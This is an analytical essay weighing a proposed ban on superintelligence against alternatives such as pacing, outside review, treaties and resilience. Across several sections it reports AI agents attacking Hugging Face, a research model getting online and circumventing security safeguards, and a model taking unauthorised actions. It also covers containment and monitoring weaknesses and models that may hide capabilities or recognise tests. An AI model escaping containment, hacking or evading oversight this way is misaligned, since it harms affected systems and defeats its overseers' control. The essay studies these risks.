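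Prominent Chinese scientists share the signatories' fears. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the extinction statement in May 2023. In March 2024 Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and Bengio in endorsing a list of red lines drawn up in Beijing. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. These signatures are good evidence that concern about AI extends beyond the West, but scientists do not set Chinese government policy, so they are weak evidence of what the government will do.

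The Chinese government has warned about AI while refusing to slow its development. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), the minister of state security listed six principal risks in September 2026, including a threat to the country's political regime. That weekend, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) noted that Amodei had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo may have been addressing that argument as much as the call for a slowdown.

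Relations then improved somewhat. After a state visit later that month, the ministry said the two presidents had discussed AI in depth and that countries could "seek consensus" as the technology developed (People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026)). A few days later Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

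None of this amounts to support for a ban. Thibodeau points out that the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down and that China's record of the meeting is short. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Beijing seems willing to discuss the danger, which is more than many American opponents of a ban expected, but a treaty would require it to stop work that its companies are openly pursuing.

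Tegmark is more hopeful. He told Ball that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with AI tools that people control. The other, which he calls a suicide race, is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He thinks the Communist Party would never let a Chinese company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he said that Musk warned senior Chinese officials of this in spring 2023, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. But China had published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, some seven weeks before Musk's trip to Beijing, so his warning can't have prompted the draft. Tegmark's broader point about the party's desire for control is plausible, but its leaders might trust their own scientists, as Soviet leaders did with anthrax.

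Supporters of a treaty also have an answer for countries that refuse to join. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025, which was meant to disrupt Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons. The strike is a precedent for using force against a country without nuclear weapons, but it is a poor guide to enforcing the treaty against China or the United States, because attacking either could start a nuclear war. The treaty could probably hold back smaller countries if both powers wanted it to, but their own compliance would depend on inspection and self-interest.

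### The danger of a strong enforcer

Ball has a deeper objection than China. He fears that a ban would create an institution with dangerous powers of its own. His argument in the debate with Tegmark went roughly as follows:

1. A law has to define superintelligence, and any workable definition will also cover systems that people would want.
2. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. Someone has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a restricted setting.
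3. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that work.
4. That group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind".

Ball's worst fear is a tyranny in which a few people control the AI, a protected class below them lives off legal privileges, and most people have little say in anything. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licences for AI developers, would make this much more likely. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can lock a society into arrangements it can't later undo. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global bodies needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

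The third step of Ball's argument fits the superintelligence statement well, because its signatories want a ban that scientists can eventually lift, and someone has to do the research that would justify lifting it. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that opposed ever building superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubts that in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but Ball's position is consistent, because a permanent ban needs no authorised builders. It still needs inspectors, so it would remove only part of the danger.

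The fourth step is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites around the world for decades without becoming a world government, partly because it has no army and depends on its members for money. The draft treaty would give the United States and China a veto each, and two rivals are unlikely to agree to build a joint tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course creates more. The more serious worry is that a government could easily turn monitoring set up to stop superintelligence on its own critics. Such monitoring would track where thousands of software researchers work, which nuclear inspectors do not need to know.

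#### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark replied that the law could set safety standards, as it does for medicines, without defining superintelligence or creating a world authority. A company would have to give independent experts a quantitative case that its system would not cause certain harms, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the American government. If the case failed, the company could improve the system and try again. He pointed out that before construction starts, the designers of a nuclear reactor must show that they expect a meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but they can choose any design that meets that limit.

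He also cited thalidomide, wrongly saying that it had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. An American regulator, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug, and her refusal supports his case better than his own version does.

Ball doubted that standards could work this way. Aviation regulators check thousands of specific details, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, rather than asking a company to prove that a plane will never crash. They can specify these because engineers have decades of experience with planes. AI is so general, he argued, that its regulator would need authority over almost everything, and other people would use that authority for their own ends. He imagined a future model that was safe and useful but replaced some workers. Judges voting only on whether it would take over the world would approve it unanimously, but a panel that included trade unions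 might block it.

Tegmark answers the problem of definition well, since a list of forbidden outcomes is easier to write than a definition of intelligence. But someone would still have to enforce the rules. An American regulator has no power over a laboratory in Beijing, so China would have to set similar standards, and each country would have to trust the other's inspectors. His standards might also amount to a ban in practice. He and his students calculated that one popular method of controlling a superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even under their most optimistic assumptions, and no regulator would approve a method with that failure rate.

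Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. He and Tegmark mainly disagree about how likely it is. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. If the risk is 0.01%, even a perfect ban would prevent less harm than almost any enforcer would cause, but if it is 90%, even a fairly oppressive enforcer might be worth having. The argument about tyranny therefore matters most to people whose estimates lie between these two, such as Hinton.

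### Bostrom on the deaths that delay would cause

Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, with his 2014 book of that name. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he stresses the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might find cures for both. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

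His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

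The choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points. Under the model's assumptions, 2.5% of people die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is short. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

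| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. In the middle row, the formula in the paper's appendix implies launching once the risk of killing everyone has dropped to about 19%, however high it started.

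Bostrom describes a real trade-off, but that figure depends on an assumption that overstates the harm of a short delay. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is less than 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people who have 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk, and a world that started at 20% would wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

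The best delay also depends on how people value future years of life. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero.

#### Whose lives count

The model counts only people who are alive today, and their interests differ. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left to live would accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

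Counting future generations has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, because extinction would prevent their lives, whereas a ten-year delay would hardly affect most of them. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. He left that analysis for future work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that this lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it. The complaint is partly fair, because although Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, he also offers a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

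In the break-even test, *c* is the share of everything at stake that each year of delay loses, and it depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, and superintelligence would end death at once, *c* is about 0.8 points. A ten-year ban then loses eight points in lives alone, far more than the three points it gains in the first illustration. If future people also count, the 62 million deaths a year are a smaller share of the total. At four times as many lives, *c* falls to 0.2 and the ban breaks even. That requires counting about 24 billion future people rather than trillions, roughly as many as will be born in the next two centuries at the current rate. The real threshold is probably lower, since no technology would end death overnight.

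Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also objects that a model of life expectancy does not describe what people want, because he thinks most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. And he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient accepts a risk to their own life, while launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's. However, dying patients who would gladly take that risk have not consented to a delay either.

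#### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom's slogan means moving quickly until a superintelligence is nearly ready and then pausing before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers could then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

If Bostrom is right, a ban today would stop work too early and waste time that would be more useful later. But his plan for a late pause requires people to keep a nearly finished superintelligence contained while they study it. In the summer of 2026, several of the leading companies could not reliably contain much weaker models. The plan also requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop. Bostrom accepts that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and that it is unclear which developer that is. A late pause would therefore probably need the same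 agreement between rivals as an early ban, with less time to negotiate it.

### Helping the largest companies

A ban could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Under the draft treaty, the companies that already had the best models would keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally train a model as large. Downloadable models would provide some competition, unless governments restricted them as well.

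Safety standards have a milder version of this problem. A $20 million safety case adds 0.2% to the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% to the budget of one that spends $100 million. Ball also expects established businesses in other industries to use the regulator as a "cudgel" against AI that threatens them.

A ban could entrench the companies that own the best existing models, which is a reason to design it carefully rather than reject it outright. Regulators could make those companies license their models at a fair price, or exempt small developers whose models are far below any dangerous level. Most of the leading companies' executives did not sign the superintelligence statement, and they do not seem to think a ban would benefit them.

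### What happens when a ban ends

Companies could still build computers and improve training methods during a ban on training models. Bostrom warns that the resulting "overhang" could make the eventual advance more dangerous than steady progress. Suppose that during a five-year ban the computing power available to developers doubles every year, while better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year. When the ban ends, a developer could carry out a training run about 7,800 times as effective as the last one before the ban (2^5 × 3^5). Without a ban, developers would have reached the intermediate levels one at a time, and everyone could have learned from the failures of weaker systems.

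The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers. If the draft treaty's limits on chip and algorithm research held annual growth to 30% in computing and 10% in methods, the jump after five years would be only about sixfold. Governments could also lift a ban gradually. Raising the limit tenfold every six months would spread even the larger jump over about two years. So the objection is strong against a simple halt to training but much weaker against the treaty, although the treaty needs more intrusive controls to achieve this.

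Other critics fear the opposite, that development would never restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, which would dry up during a pause and be hard to revive. If that is right, there would be few idle chips and little danger of a jump, so a critic cannot consistently make both objections to the same ban.

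Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence would be so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. That seems right for a ban in a few countries, where people could see what countries without a ban were gaining. A worldwide ban would leave no such example. Bostrom thinks it would be especially likely to become permanent for that reason, and an expiry date would be a sensible protection.

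### How the objections change the break-even test

In the test's first illustration, a ten-year ban gained three points and lost two. The next table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the ban to only break even.

| Objection | Term | Value in the illustration | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects and cheating by rivals | *q*, the chance that the ban holds | 0.5 | 0.33 |
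| Lives lost to delay | *c*, the cost of each year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Abuse by the enforcer; entrenched companies | *h*, the harm the ban does | 1 | 2 |
| A sudden jump afterwards | *p*1, the risk that remains | 4 | 6 |
| A ban that never ends | *T*, its length in years | 10 | 20 |

Objections that are each too weak to defeat a ban can defeat it together. If *q* fell to 0.45, *p*1 rose to 4.5, *c* rose to 0.13 and *h* rose to 1.3, the ban would gain about 2.5 points and lose 2.6, even though each change would be well short of its break-even value.

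Improving one term can also make another worse. Suppose governments gave the enforcer much stronger powers, which raised *q* to 0.8 but also raised *h* to 3. The ban would be far more likely to hold, but it would gain 4.8 points and lose 4, so its net benefit would shrink from 1 point to 0.8.

A failed ban could also raise the risk, a possibility the table omits because the test assumes the risk would stay the same. Bostrom fears that a ban with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. If a failed ban raised the risk from 10% to 12% in this way, the expected gain would fall from three points to two, equal to the ban's downside.

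## Measures short of a ban and what has been tried

Some signatories of the letters and many critics of a ban would rather slow AI companies down, inspect them, agree on narrower international rules or strengthen society's defences. These measures usually do less harm than a ban if they turn out to be unnecessary. By December 2026 people had tried all of them, though mostly on a small scale.

### Slowing down voluntarily

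On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

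Under pacing, as Amodei uses the word, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

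Rival chief executives quickly backed the call, Gibson (2026) reported two days later in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted favourable responses from Sam Altman and Elon Musk but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning the race. The employees who asked in July for government help with pacing had faced a related complaint from critics, who said the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

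The two leading companies did stop some of it, four times in all.

| Company | When | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | The summer's incidents |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Training of some unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
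| Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's August pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, did not solve the problem. Another of its models got online about a month later, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had circumvented security safeguards. The September pause led to more definite changes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also began to require a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. These are sensible repairs, and they were well worth an eleven-day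 pause. Anthropic's first pause is less well documented. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, linked it to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's second delay, a six-week one announced on 30 November, was supposed to improve security and alignment before anything went wrong, but it will probably gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay's length, although the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, has stopped. Anthropic's researchers and existing models can keep looking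 for better methods, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find.

Amodei announced a second measure that the forecasters prefer. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. A waiting period slows the feedback loop each time a better model arrives, while a late start happens only once. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

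| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If the forecasts are roughly right, however, Anthropic's voluntary steps provide a few weeks, and the waiting period he wants in law provides less than half a year.

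The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because its forecasters believe making the risk very small will take many years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes companies can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not get there first. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Pacing could be enough if researchers are a year or two from solving it, but nobody has shown that they are.

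#### The antitrust suit

A joint slowdown by several companies would achieve more than a slowdown by one, but it may be illegal. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, despite the society's argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

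On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and executives can publicly praise the same idea without having an agreement. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because cautious lawyers may now advise companies not to discuss the pace of development with rivals.

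Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share security methods, but a joint limit on how fast they improve their models is much closer to what the law forbids. Such a limit would probably need an act of Congress, which is another argument for making limits compulsory.

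### Outside review

The companies are the main source for what their pauses achieved. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried to check a broader safety claim by one of them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

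A company can argue that a model is unable to do great harm, that it has no inclination to, or that people would stop it if it tried. METR gave most of the credit to the first argument and much less to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

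In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. If they did, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report's stated limitations include that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may notice more often that someone is testing them, than Anthropic believes.

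A model's weakness is a good reason to feel safe only for now, because companies are spending billions to remove it. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is of limited use if Anthropic and METR can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

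In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company's good results on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass the test. Accountants can audit a company's books because their profession agrees on what a profit is, but AI evaluators have not agreed on what a safe model is.

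The reviewers' access has improved. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't ask for any redactions. For the November review, METR also saw a good deal of other private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Amodei's first of three steps has since begun, with evaluators working at Anthropic with roughly an employee's access.

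Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But supervisors' access did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. They had 31 open findings against the bank but did not force it to fix its problems in time. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model at an AI company has even less power than a bank supervisor, who can issue orders. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block a training run or a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

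For now, the American government prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the accord would mostly risk embarrassment. But the accord does encourage steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which could make outside review normal across the industry.

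### International agreement

Governments will almost certainly miss the red lines campaign's deadline of the end of 2026 for an enforceable agreement. They had not reached one with less than four weeks left, and the most relevant formal talks, on autonomous weapons (one of the campaign's examples), will last well beyond the deadline. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

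Governments have found it much easier to agree on principles. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign points out that the United States and China had already agreed to keep AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, and that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a rule against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither commitment comes with inspectors or penalties. The campaign asked governments to do much more, within only 15 months.

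The UN General Assembly of September 2026 produced more principles. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt AI that improves itself.

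Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

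The Call's missing members matter more than its weak wording. Almost all frontier AI comes from companies based in the United States or China, and only those two governments can easily compel them. Shared alerts from Google and Meta would have been especially useful, because their containment failures came out only through the press. The Call may still help its members learn from one another, but a company that dislikes the alerts can stay out or leave.

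Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments have worked nearly that fast before. They negotiated the UN's framework convention on climate change in about 15 months and adopted it in May 1992, partly by leaving out binding limits on emissions, which they first agreed in Kyoto five years later. A framework for AI could be ready by November 2027 on similar terms, but governments would be most tempted to postpone the oversight Guterres wants. He also leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to press them.

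During the Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It was one of the smallest international steps of the autumn and may have been the most useful. Although the hotline forbids nothing, it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but it was a step the two rivals could agree on before they could agree on limits.

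### Defences that work whoever builds the AI

Pacing and inspection work only on companies that cooperate. Societal resilience means defences that protect people no matter who builds or uses the AI, including a criminal with a downloaded model or a company in a country that has signed no agreement. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

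Electricity companies have already tried one such defence. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to part of Ukraine by remotely opening circuit breakers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within hours. This would have worked equally well against an AI agent, because a manual switch has no connection to the internet. The defence depends on having manual switches and enough people who know how to use them, and a company that automates its network to save money may get rid of both. Regular practice at manual control would be a cheap precaution for the large brownout that Geoffrey Hinton expects by the end of 2027.

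Companies that make DNA to order can also help protect against biological weapons by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. A novice who wanted to build a virus with an AI model's help would probably need to buy DNA. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, with mixed results. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported in 2024 that they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 delivered.

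AI can also help people evade screening, but suppliers can improve it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer in tens of thousands of ways. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A determined attacker could still keep trying or look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. A law requiring every supplier to screen would prevent the latter, and it would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

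Resilience measures such as manual switches and DNA screening make particular attacks harder and give people time to respond. But if Hinton and Bengio are right about loss of control, a superintelligence could look for a route that nobody had defended, a limit that supporters of resilience sometimes overlook. Resilience therefore protects well against misuse and accidents with today's agents, but much less well against the danger that led people to sign the superintelligence statement.

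### What made the companies slow down

More than three years passed after the pause letter of March 2023 without the long halt its signatories wanted. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by the end of September the two leading companies had paused some training three times, each time after a containment failure. This timing is strong evidence that the incidents caused the pauses and that the 2023 statements alone could not have done so.

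Amodei's account supports the same conclusion. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, but wrote in September 2026 that pausing "made little sense back then". He thought the models were so weak that studying them to make later AI safe would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He attributes his change of mind to the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He has some interest in saying this, since it spares him from admitting that the critics of 2023 were right, but the dates support his account.

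Other documents have borrowed from the statements. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter of July, which he had signed, and his essay links to it. Bernie Sanders's draft Senate bill on data centres, which Congress has not passed, quotes two of the statements. The borrowing shows that the writers had read the statements they used and found them useful, but they might have written the essay and the bill anyway.

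Signing also seems to predict little about how a company will behave. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement and Meta's leaders did not, yet Google was no more open than Meta about its containment failures.

The statements could still have influenced how people understood the incidents. Without years of warnings about loss of control, a break-in by test software might have looked like an embarrassing bug. Instead, a UN scientific panel responded to the Hugging Face attack by warning that safeguards were "unravelling", and company leaders briefed the Security Council. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because everyone who reacted had already heard the warnings.

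Competition is a likely reason why the pauses were short and let most research continue, since a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. But a leading company may also gain from limits that bind everyone, and one that expects regulation has a reason to show that its own version works. Anthropic's November delay, the only one not prompted by an incident, came as control of Congress was about to change and, as Lotz reported, calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei presents the company's steps as a demonstration of the law he wants.

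Better evidence of influence would be a company or government that changed course before any incident and cited a statement as the reason in its own records, while similar organisations that had ignored the statement did not change course. Such records are normally private, but the antitrust suit could reveal some. If a judge lets it proceed, the subscribers' lawyers can demand the messages in which executives discussed why to slow down.
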